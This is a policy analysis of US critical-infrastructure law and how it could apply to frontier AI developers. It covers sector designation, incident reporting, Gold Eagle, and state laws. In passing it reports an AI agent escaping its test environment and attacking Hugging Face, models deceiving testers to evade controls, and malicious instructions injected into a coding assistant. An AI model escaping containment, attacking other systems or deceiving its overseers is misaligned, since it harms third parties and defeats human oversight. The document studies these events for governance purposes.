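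The energy secretary's power is stronger than Australia's in one respect, because the secretary does not have to show that a utility is unwilling or unable to act. But section 215A does not let federal staff take over a utility's computers. The secretary must also consult the industry's council, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, before issuing an order if there is time. In an AI emergency, the secretary could perhaps order a utility to cut power to a data centre to save the grid, but the section would not justify the same order if the aim were to stop a model in the data centre from helping criminals attack hospitals.

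The Defense Production Act applies across industries, but Congress designed it to deal with shortages. Under section 101, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other orders, if this is necessary for national defence. In April 2020 the health department used the act to contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. The act protects companies that comply from liability to customers whose orders they delay. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

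If a developer lost most of its computing capacity, officials might use a priority order to make it serve hospitals or power companies first. That would give legal force to the kind of priority list that CISA could only recommend during the pandemic. An order to switch off a model would be much harder to justify. Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and under federal rules an allocation order can require a company to refrain from an activity. But these orders are meant to direct scarce goods to where the country needs them, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model in plentiful supply would have a strong argument that the act did not apply.

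## How does an industry become a sector, and what follows in law?

In the United States the president decides which industries are critical infrastructure sectors, normally after a recommendation from the secretary of homeland security. Designation gives an industry a lead agency, a place in federal planning and better access to government help. It brings few duties and gives officials none of the emergency powers that Australia's home affairs minister has. In three decisions since 2017, officials made election infrastructure a subsector but left space systems and the bioeconomy without sectors of their own.

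### Who decides

Congress has never defined a sector. The usual definition, from a 2013 Department of Homeland Security (DHS) plan, is a "logical collection of assets, systems, or networks" that serves a common function. DHS (2021) acknowledged the lack of a statutory definition in a report required by section 9002(b) of that year's defence authorisation act. CISA, which led the work, counted at least 12 changes to the list of sectors since 1996. At least six of them also changed which agencies were in charge.

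Presidents made the largest changes by directive, but secretaries of homeland security have also made some. HSPD-7 allowed the secretary to add sectors, and the secretary added critical manufacturing in 2008. PPD-21 let the secretary approve changes after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. A sector can also lose its separate status. In 2013 postal services became part of the transportation sector, and national monuments became part of government facilities.

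The 2021 act made the procedure more formal. Under section 652a of title 6 of the U.S. Code, the secretary evaluates the list at least every five years, in consultation with CISA's director and the lead agencies, and recommends any changes. The president then has 180 days to review the recommendation, revise the list as appropriate and explain the decision to Congress. The government must publish any designation in the Federal Register.

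Section 652a does not stop a president from adding a sector without a recommendation, and Congress could create one by statute. Whether a secretary could still add one alone is less clear, because NSM-22 rescinded PPD-21 and section 652a leaves the decision to the president. If the five-year period between evaluations runs from CISA's November 2021 report, the next evaluation fell due in November 2026. That evaluation gives supporters of an AI sector a formal occasion to ask for one.

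### Four tests

CISA found that earlier changes had followed no consistent criteria, so it proposed some. Its framework has five questions, but the first two belong together, which leaves four tests:

1. Does the proposed sector consist of a coherent group of assets, systems or networks with a common function?
2. Could disrupting it have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
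3. Does it face risks that existing laws, policies and governance structures do not fully address?
4. Do the main organisations in it need to work together beyond what existing arrangements allow?

If the answer to all four is yes, officials should recommend designation.

The second test repeats the legal definition of critical infrastructure. Because of the other three, something can meet that definition and still not have its own sector. An industry that already has capable regulators may fail the third test, and one whose companies already meet in another sector's council may fail the fourth. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, words the fourth test more generously. It asks only whether the sector would "meaningfully benefit" from coordination, while CISA wanted both a need and a clear benefit.

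The tests are not binding. CISA described the process as a deliberation with agencies and industry, not "a fixed algorithm", and set no threshold for any of the answers. It also noted that the United States already had well above the average number of sectors in a 2018 international survey, and cautioned that having too many could fragment the work.

### Election infrastructure

Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, made election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities on 6 January 2017, the same day intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The subsector includes polling places, voting machines and voter registration databases. Many state and local election officials opposed the decision, as Johnson acknowledged when he announced it. States run American elections, and the officials feared that federal help would turn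 into federal control. Johnson replied that designation would not mean a federal takeover or federal regulation.

CISA wrote its tests four years later, but they help to explain the dispute. Election systems are a coherent group with an obvious common function, and an attack that cast doubt on a national result could plausibly do debilitating harm. There was also a gap in governance, since county election offices had little access to intelligence about foreign hackers. The fourth test would have been harder to meet, because CISA wants the main organisations in a proposed sector to help reach a "collective answer" to each question, and in January 2017 many of them would have answered no. Johnson designated election systems anyway, so an industry's opposition does not prevent designation.

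State and local officials did take part once the arrangements were in place. The subsector had a government council by the end of 2017 and its own ISAC in 2018. But designation did not guarantee the support that was meant to follow from it. The ISAC depended on federal money, and CISA stopped funding it in early 2025.

Johnson's choice of a subsector was also easier to carry out, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already led the government facilities sector jointly with the General Services Administration, so nobody had to agree on a new lead agency. DHS later noted that the government had no agreed definition of a subsector and that practice varied widely between sectors.

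### Space systems and the bioeconomy

In its 2021 report, CISA suggested evaluating two more candidates against the tests. These were space systems, such as satellites and the ground stations that control them, and the bioeconomy, which uses biotechnology to make products such as medicines, crops and industrial materials. CISA saw an "opportunity" to designate both, "depending on a review process", as quoted in Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022).

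Supporters of a space sector have since overstated how firm CISA's position was. Mark Montgomery told Congress in April 2026 that CISA had acknowledged that space systems "should be designated". His testimony, published as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), is more convincing on the risks. Satellite signals help to synchronise the power grid and time financial transactions, and one of the first attacks of the war in Ukraine was a Russian cyberattack on an American satellite company. CSC 2.0, a think tank that continues the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission, had also recommended designation in 2023, after interviewing more than 30 experts.

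Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo on key* (2024) reports that Biden added neither space nor the bioeconomy as a sector when he issued NSM-22. According to press accounts cited by ARI, senior officials said a separate space sector did not "make sense" because space was already so much a part of "many different sectors". They thought the risks to the bioeconomy were "not unique enough to merit a new sector".

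The bioeconomy failed the third test because officials thought existing arrangements dealt with similar risks. Space had trouble with the first because its assets already served many sectors. ARI attributes the refusals partly to existing regulation, since the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already oversee parts of the space industry. That may have influenced officials, but they did not give it as their reason for refusing space. The reason they gave would be a harder objection to overcome for an AI sector, because AI is spread at least as widely across other sectors.

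Rivalry between agencies probably also mattered. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that the attempt to create a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". Every agency had to accept the same lead agency. CISA's tests do not measure this difficulty, although its framework includes criteria for choosing a lead agency: expertise, the industry's trust, and the staff and money to do the work.

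Montgomery wants Congress to make space the 17th sector, with NASA as lead agency but no new regulation. He argues that space needs a lead agency because CISA, NASA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and others now share responsibility for it. His point is fair, but his plan would leave much of that division in place, because the Pentagon would still lead on military space and CISA would still handle satellite communications.

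Officials have continued to treat space as critical without making it a sector. In April 2026 Steve Casapulla, who leads CISA's work on infrastructure security, said space-based assets were "part of the nation's critical infrastructure". This is consistent with the legal definition, which does not mention sectors.

Hayden said cloud computing companies have also sought a designation. Montgomery, however, did not recommend a new sector for cloud services and data centres, which already fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. He asked Congress to make CISA explain how it divides them between the two sectors. A joint task force on the two sectors' supply chains might have helped, but it expired in January 2026, and DHS had not yet decided its future when Montgomery testified.

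### What designation brings

| Effect | Where it comes from | How much it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency | Presidential designation; duties in section 665d | The firmest effect, because Congress wrote the duties into law |
| A sector risk plan | NSM-22 | Plans are often years late |
| Federal services and intelligence | CISA and other agencies | Valuable if the agencies have enough staff |
| Possible listing as a systemically important entity | NSM-22 | Does not require a new sector |
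| Duty to report cyber incidents | The 2022 reporting law, CIRCIA | Depends on a rule that is not yet final |

The lead agency matters most because it has legal duties even if the industry has never organised itself. A company council does not form automatically.

The planning benefit of becoming a sector is weaker in practice than NSM-22 suggests. The memorandum calls for new sector plans every two years and a national plan that draws on them. DHS promised the first such national plan for 2025, but it had not appeared when Montgomery testified in April 2026. The last finished national plan dated from 2013. A new AI sector could therefore wait a long time for a plan, and DHS would be writing it while NSM-22 was under review.

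Federal services would be more immediately useful. Hayden said these include incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge. He also said that designation puts an industry in a special category, which affects how agencies divide limited resources. An AI developer might value classified warnings about foreign attempts to steal its models more than free software. But CISA is short of staff, and designating a new sector would not give it more analysts.

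### Systemically important entities

A sector includes companies of very different sizes, so the government also tries to identify the few whose failure would do the most damage. This effort began in 2013, when an executive order required DHS to list infrastructure where a cyberattack could reasonably cause "catastrophic regional or national effects". Biden's list of systemically important entities, in NSM-22, builds on this idea.

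The list helps officials decide whom to assist first. ARI wants an order designating AI as a sector to identify such companies within it, so that the government can prioritize them. But the Department of Homeland Security described this kind of ranking as work done "within and across" sectors, regardless of which sectors are designated. CISA could in principle list a frontier AI developer now if enough hospitals, banks and agencies depended on it.

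The congressional cybersecurity commission recommended a stronger version of the list, with legal force, that would let the secretary designate high-priority infrastructure and require certain actions from its owners. In 2021 CISA proposed studying whether the government needed new powers of this kind. NSM-22 created the list without such powers, since a presidential memorandum cannot impose duties on companies unless an existing law allows it. A listed developer might receive more attention from CISA, but it would not have to give officials access to its models.

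### Reporting cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the main exception to the voluntary approach. It will require covered companies to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

These duties have not yet begun. Congress gave CISA until March 2024 to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* reported a new target of May 2026, which CISA also missed. In June, CISA held town halls to hear more views. *CISA Town Halls Signal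 Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) examines those meetings for clues to the final rule. A lapse in DHS funding had delayed the meetings, and CISA then aimed to finish the rule by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

CISA finally sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House often clears such rules within weeks. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other regulators have their own requirements. Many companies had asked for narrower coverage and closer alignment with those requirements. The rule's text was not public and it was unclear how much CISA had changed,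 according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 article from the law firm Wiley.

### Would designation bring AI developers under CIRCIA?

ARI argues that designating AI as a sector would subject it to CIRCIA. This is partly right, because the act covers only organisations in a critical infrastructure sector. But AI developers may already be in the information technology sector, since their services fit easily within it. This is so even though the leading developers are not on that sector's council, because joining is voluntary.

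A company in a sector has to report only if it also meets the definition of a covered entity in CISA's rule. Under the 2024 proposal, any company in a sector would be covered if it was too large to count as a small business in its industry, and so would many smaller technology companies that supply the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would easily pass the size test. Unless the final rule is much narrower, they will probably have to report whether or not AI becomes a sector.

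A new sector could create a legal complication because CIRCIA defines its scope by the 16 sectors in PPD-21, which is no longer in force. CISA would presumably argue that the act follows the current list, but a company that belonged only to a 17th sector could dispute that. It would be easier to cover developers if officials made clear that developers also remained in the IT sector. CISA could say so in the final rule or in guidance, without waiting for the president.

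CIRCIA coverage would still leave out many of frontier AI's dangers, because the law deals with attacks on a company's own systems. If hackers stole a model's weights, the developer would probably have to report the theft. If criminals used an ordinary paid account to write software that shut down a water plant, the water company might have to report the attack, but the developer probably would not, because its own systems would have worked normally. A model deceiving its testers would not be a cyber incident, so any duty to report it would have to come from another law, such as the new state laws on AI incidents.

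### What designation does not create

Designation on its own does not create:

- a licence that a developer needs before it can train or sell a model;
- a safety standard that a model must meet;
- a right for officials to inspect a company or test its products;
- a power to order a company to withdraw a product or suspend a service;
- a duty to join a council or act on a warning.

Some sectors have rules like these, but the rules come from other laws. Banks had examiners and nuclear plants had licences long before the government began listing sectors. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged the "inherent limitations" of purely voluntary approaches. It thought that some sectors met their security goals better than others probably because different laws applied to them.

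The choice of lead agency can matter because designating a sector does not widen the agency's regulatory authority. DHS treats existing authority as one of the main grounds for giving an agency a sector, because a regulator can follow advice with an order. If the Commerce Department led an AI sector, it could use its existing powers over exports, but it would not gain any over how safely a model behaved in an American hospital.

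ARI expects the lead agency to develop security standards and to coordinate the use of laws such as the Defense Production Act. An agency could publish standards, encourage companies to adopt them, and advise the president on using existing powers. But ARI separately asks Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines for AI infrastructure, which would be unnecessary if designation already gave it that power. Even those baselines would mainly protect data centres and models from attack, and would not let an official switch off a model that was working as its developer intended.

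## What arrangements already link AI developers and the government?

AI developers and federal officials already exchange information through several arrangements, nearly all voluntary and most created in 2026. The most developed, Gold Eagle, deals with flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. None of the arrangements sets out what developers and officials would do together if a model itself were causing harm. When the government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

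### The board that DHS closed

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was the first attempt to bring AI companies' chief executives into infrastructure protection. President Biden called for it in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in April 2024 and exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

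The secretary of homeland security chaired the board and could appoint up to 35 members and remove them at any time. The first 22 included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. The heads of an airline and an oil company, civil rights leaders and academics were also members. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

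The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board dealt with the use of AI by companies that run infrastructure. Its duties were "solely advisory in nature", according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The notice contains no procedure for reporting an incident or calling the members together in an emergency.

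The board's main product was a framework of voluntary recommendations, which DHS published in November 2024. It advised developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. It also advised cloud companies to watch for suspicious activity and set up clear ways to report it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Noem closed the board that March along with CIPAC, about ten months after the board began and before it could find out who had followed the advice.

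The board was probably useful partly because it helped members get to know government officials. Electricity executives had found it helpful that they already knew the officials when Hurricane Sandy hit. But because the board had so many kinds of members, it was better suited to writing general principles than to working out why a model had gone wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the missing AI-ISAC

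Developers also have a body of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
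- new capabilities that could help someone do large-scale harm.

The six companies' agreement to warn one another is the closest thing frontier developers have to an ISAC. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was not among the six. The agreement would be useful early in an emergency in which the same trick worked on several companies' models. But the government is not a party to it, so officials learn of a warning only if a company chooses to tell them. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often or how quickly members warn one another.

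The US government promised an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025. DHS was to create it with the White House cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably exchange warnings and brief officials, who could then alert infrastructure operators to dangers such as malicious software that acts on its own.

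In February 2026, Nick Andersen, who has since become CISA's acting director, called the planned AI information-sharing center a "pre-decisional memo". He knew of no launch date and said officials wanted to avoid copying private groups that already did similar work (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The center does not appear to have launched, more than 16 months after it was promised.

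IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for the IT industry, had argued against a new body soon after the plan came out. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomed the plan's interest in sharing intelligence but wanted existing centres to do the work. IT-ISAC would benefit from that arrangement, but it is still a reasonable way to start quickly, because a new centre has to recruit analysts and earn its members' trust before anyone will report problems to it.

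Developers can share information about cyber threats to AI systems directly with CISA. In January 2025, the agency published a playbook for these voluntary exchanges, with a checklist for sharing information and a list of ways CISA might use it (Smith 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*). CISA has since lost about a third of its staff.

### Early access to new models

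On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for officials to examine the models most capable of hacking before other organisations receive them.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
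2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before partners get access, not before public release, so officials could see a model well before ordinary customers do. Trump also told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use such models where appropriate. Small organisations like these did not take part in the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs about Mythos.

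A developer can refuse to take part, and the order bars using its framework to require a licence or other approval to release a model. Officials who found something alarming could ask for a delay but could not use the order to impose one. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to design a pathogen would not qualify.

Another group looks at a wider range of dangers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a task force under CAISI that tests models for national security risks. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Its founding members included the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health as well as the military and intelligence agencies. Developers are not members, but it would be sensible for them to call these officials first in an emergency,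 because some of the officials may already have tested the model.

### The order to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could get a model withdrawn without any voluntary framework. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanding that it suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

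Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied with the US government's order (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The administration relaxed the order some weeks later.

The letter worked within hours, far faster than companies could have negotiated an agreement. If several developers' models had the same flaw, the department could presumably send each developer a letter, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem with a joint pause.

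Export controls are an awkward tool for an AI emergency because they govern which foreigners may receive a technology. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using both models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic shut off everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer that had such controls could obey the next letter and keep serving Americans, including any who were misusing the model. The order, as reported, also set no priorities among users, so a hospital lost access at the same time as everyone else.

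### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also created Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026. Its purpose is to help software makers and infrastructure operators cope with the large number of flaws that AI models now find. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Officials and lawyers have described roughly this process:

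1. A participant submits a flaw that an AI model has found. The government also plans to search for flaws with commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.
2. Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports and checks that the flaw is real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are the most urgent.
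4. The software's maker receives the details through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose, and writes a patch.
5. Infrastructure operators get the patch and install it.

The first three steps could save a good deal of effort. If five companies use similar models to check the same widely used program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and without these steps its maintainers would have to read five reports about each one. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that smaller operators, such as local governments, could gain the most because they may not be able to find and fix such flaws alone.

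Nobody has published results showing whether Gold Eagle works. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws. It gave no figures for how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to repair, and neither did GovCIO's account in August or the law firm Wiley's in September.

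Lawyers at another firm listed what else was missing in Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The announcement did not disclose:

- which AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators take part;
- how Gold Eagle chooses the software to test;
- how long participants keep a flaw to themselves before telling anyone else;
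- whether software makers have promised to write patches, or operators to install them.

Some secrecy is justified because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The government could publish the names of the main participants and a monthly count of repaired flaws, which would help attackers much less.

The White House's Gold Eagle initiative coordinates repairs of cybersecurity vulnerabilities but does not direct companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Their assessment is fair. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but an operator may still have to shut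 down equipment to install a patch, and a small company may have nobody available to do it.

The clearinghouse's legal footing is also weak. Officials rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies that report vulnerabilities. If Congress did not renew the act, one official told reporters, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). By November the act's expiry date had moved from September to December, so companies still could not rely on it for long (Constantin 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Wiley's lawyers suggest in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the act lapses.

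Companies may hesitate to report flaws even while the act is in force. Shane Barney, a former federal security official who now works for a security company, told GovCIO that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report. He thought they would be especially reluctant to disclose flaws that nobody could yet fix, although these are among the flaws that other users most need to know about.

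Wiley points out that companies should report an attack in progress through existing incident-reporting channels, not Gold Eagle. If criminals were using a model to break into hospitals, Gold Eagle could speed up the repair of the flaw they were exploiting. But it has no announced role in finding the criminals' accounts or deciding whether the developer should restrict the model.

### The White House Accord and its task force

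On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train their own models. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

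On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure organisations and civil society. It is officially called the Super Intelligence Force, after the president's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

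The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met the task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
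| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have independent board members meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

One purpose of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That goal is useful after the events of 2026, but the companies set their own internal standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments requires a company or its auditor to tell the government about a dangerous incident.

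Over the summer, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. At a meeting on 12 November, task force members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the task force's vice chairs, said there had been progress on the standards, but the administration did not announce any standards.

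The delays are the best argument for such standards. Hugging Face was the victim in the first case, but an agent that escaped the same way could have attacked a hospital. A warning two months later is useful for research but comes too late to protect the next victim.

CISA has been absent from the task force's public work. The agency was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the group (Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Experts later warned that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may still be contributing privately, and it has formal duties under Executive Order 14409. But the task force has taken on some of the coordination that CISA is supposed to do, so a power company that suspects an AI agent is inside its network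 could reasonably be unsure whom to call.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is another of the task force's vice chairs, but his presence gives the companies no antitrust protection. Asking the companies for joint advice could still trigger FACA unless they met under ANCHOR-CI.

### What developers must report to states

California and New York have gone further than the federal government by making some reports compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue,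 72 hours to report. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

These deadlines would have mattered for disclosures that came months late, but only if the incidents counted. California's definition covers:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
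- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet any of the first three conditions, since there are no reports that it hurt anyone. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had used the kind of deception described in the fourth condition. An agent could therefore escape and attack another company without California law requiring the developer to report it.

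California officials may share SB 53 reports with the federal government but do not have to. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, which should make developers more candid, and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The Office of Emergency Services has experience with wildfires and earthquakes, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to restrict a model. A report would therefore alert the state but might not reach the hospitals or power companies in danger.

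### Who would do what in an emergency?

The June order also showed that developers and officials had arranged little for communicating with the public. Anthropic announced the shutdown itself, and a US official confirmed the letter to reporters. In electricity and finance, the crisis bodies' job includes agreeing on public messages, but no AI channel does this.

The table covers five functions that an emergency involving a model would probably require. It leaves out the accord, whose commitments concern each company's own precautions, and the AI-ISAC, which does not seem to exist yet.

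| Function | Does a channel cover it? | Existing channel | What no channel covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Partly | Frontier Model Forum, among its members; CISA, for voluntary reports of cyber threats; Gold Eagle, for software flaws; California and soon New York, for the gravest incidents | A federal duty to report that a model has escaped its developer's control |
| Joint diagnosis | Partly | Gold Eagle, for software flaws; TRAINS and early access under Executive Order 14409, for testing models | An agreed way for developers and officials to investigate a released model that is doing harm |
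| Restriction of a model | No cooperative channel | Export controls, for access by foreign nationals | A joint decision on what to restrict, who keeps access and when service resumes |
| Public communication | No | None | A common message to users and the public |
| Recovery | Partly | Gold Eagle, for software patches | Restoring an AI service safely, and helping customers who depend on it in the meantime |

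## Should frontier AI be made a sector?

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The proposed sector runs from chip factories to chatbots, so frontier developers would be only part of it. A sector of frontier developers alone would be easier to organise, but there is less evidence that losing one of them would do debilitating harm. It is also unclear whether a system designed to keep services running suits a technology that officials may need to switch off.

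### What ARI proposes

ARI counts an organisation, facility or technology as part of the sector if its "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The sector would have four parts:

- models, including their weights and the tools for evaluating them;
- computing, meaning AI data centres and the hardware in them;
- chips, from design and manufacture to the supply chain behind them;
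- delivery, the platforms through which customers use a model.

The sector would also include other infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as the communications lines between AI data centres. CISA and the standards agency NIST would then help decide which organisations to include, based partly on how advanced their systems were and how much harm they could do. The final sector could therefore be much smaller than the definition suggests.

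ARI gives three main reasons. First, attackers can corrupt a model's training data or imitate the model by querying it repeatedly, and existing federal rules were not written to address these dangers. Second, a few companies' models underlie many other products, so one compromise could spread widely. Third, AI and older infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. ARI's most useful example is from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

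Justice's *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* quotes Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report with Terrence Kelly, warning that an attack on AI could incapacitate health care, finance and manufacturing "at once". The Amazon case makes this more plausible, but it was a near miss and nothing stopped working.

### What others want

Few other people in the debate have asked for the same thing. Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to cover at least frontier models one day, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, expects the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators. Both were predicting what the government would do, which is weaker support than recommending it.

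Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, called for stress tests of the systems that AI relies on. He later co-wrote a longer paper, *Load-Bearing*, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare AI with the internet in the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to it and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. A faulty AI control system at a water utility might cut off the water supply, a more serious failure than a needless fraud alert from a faulty model at a bank. They want safeguards now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. They are mainly concerned with how infrastructure operators adopt AI, which is a problem whether or not AI developers have their own sector.

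The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes a narrower sector than ARI's, covering only AI data centres and led by CISA. Mark Montgomery discussed data centres at length in his April 2026 House testimony but did not ask for a new sector for them.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, is less interested in designations. He regards AI as something infrastructure produces, and in March he said that relationships should guide which agency takes the lead with an industry, according to CyberScoop.

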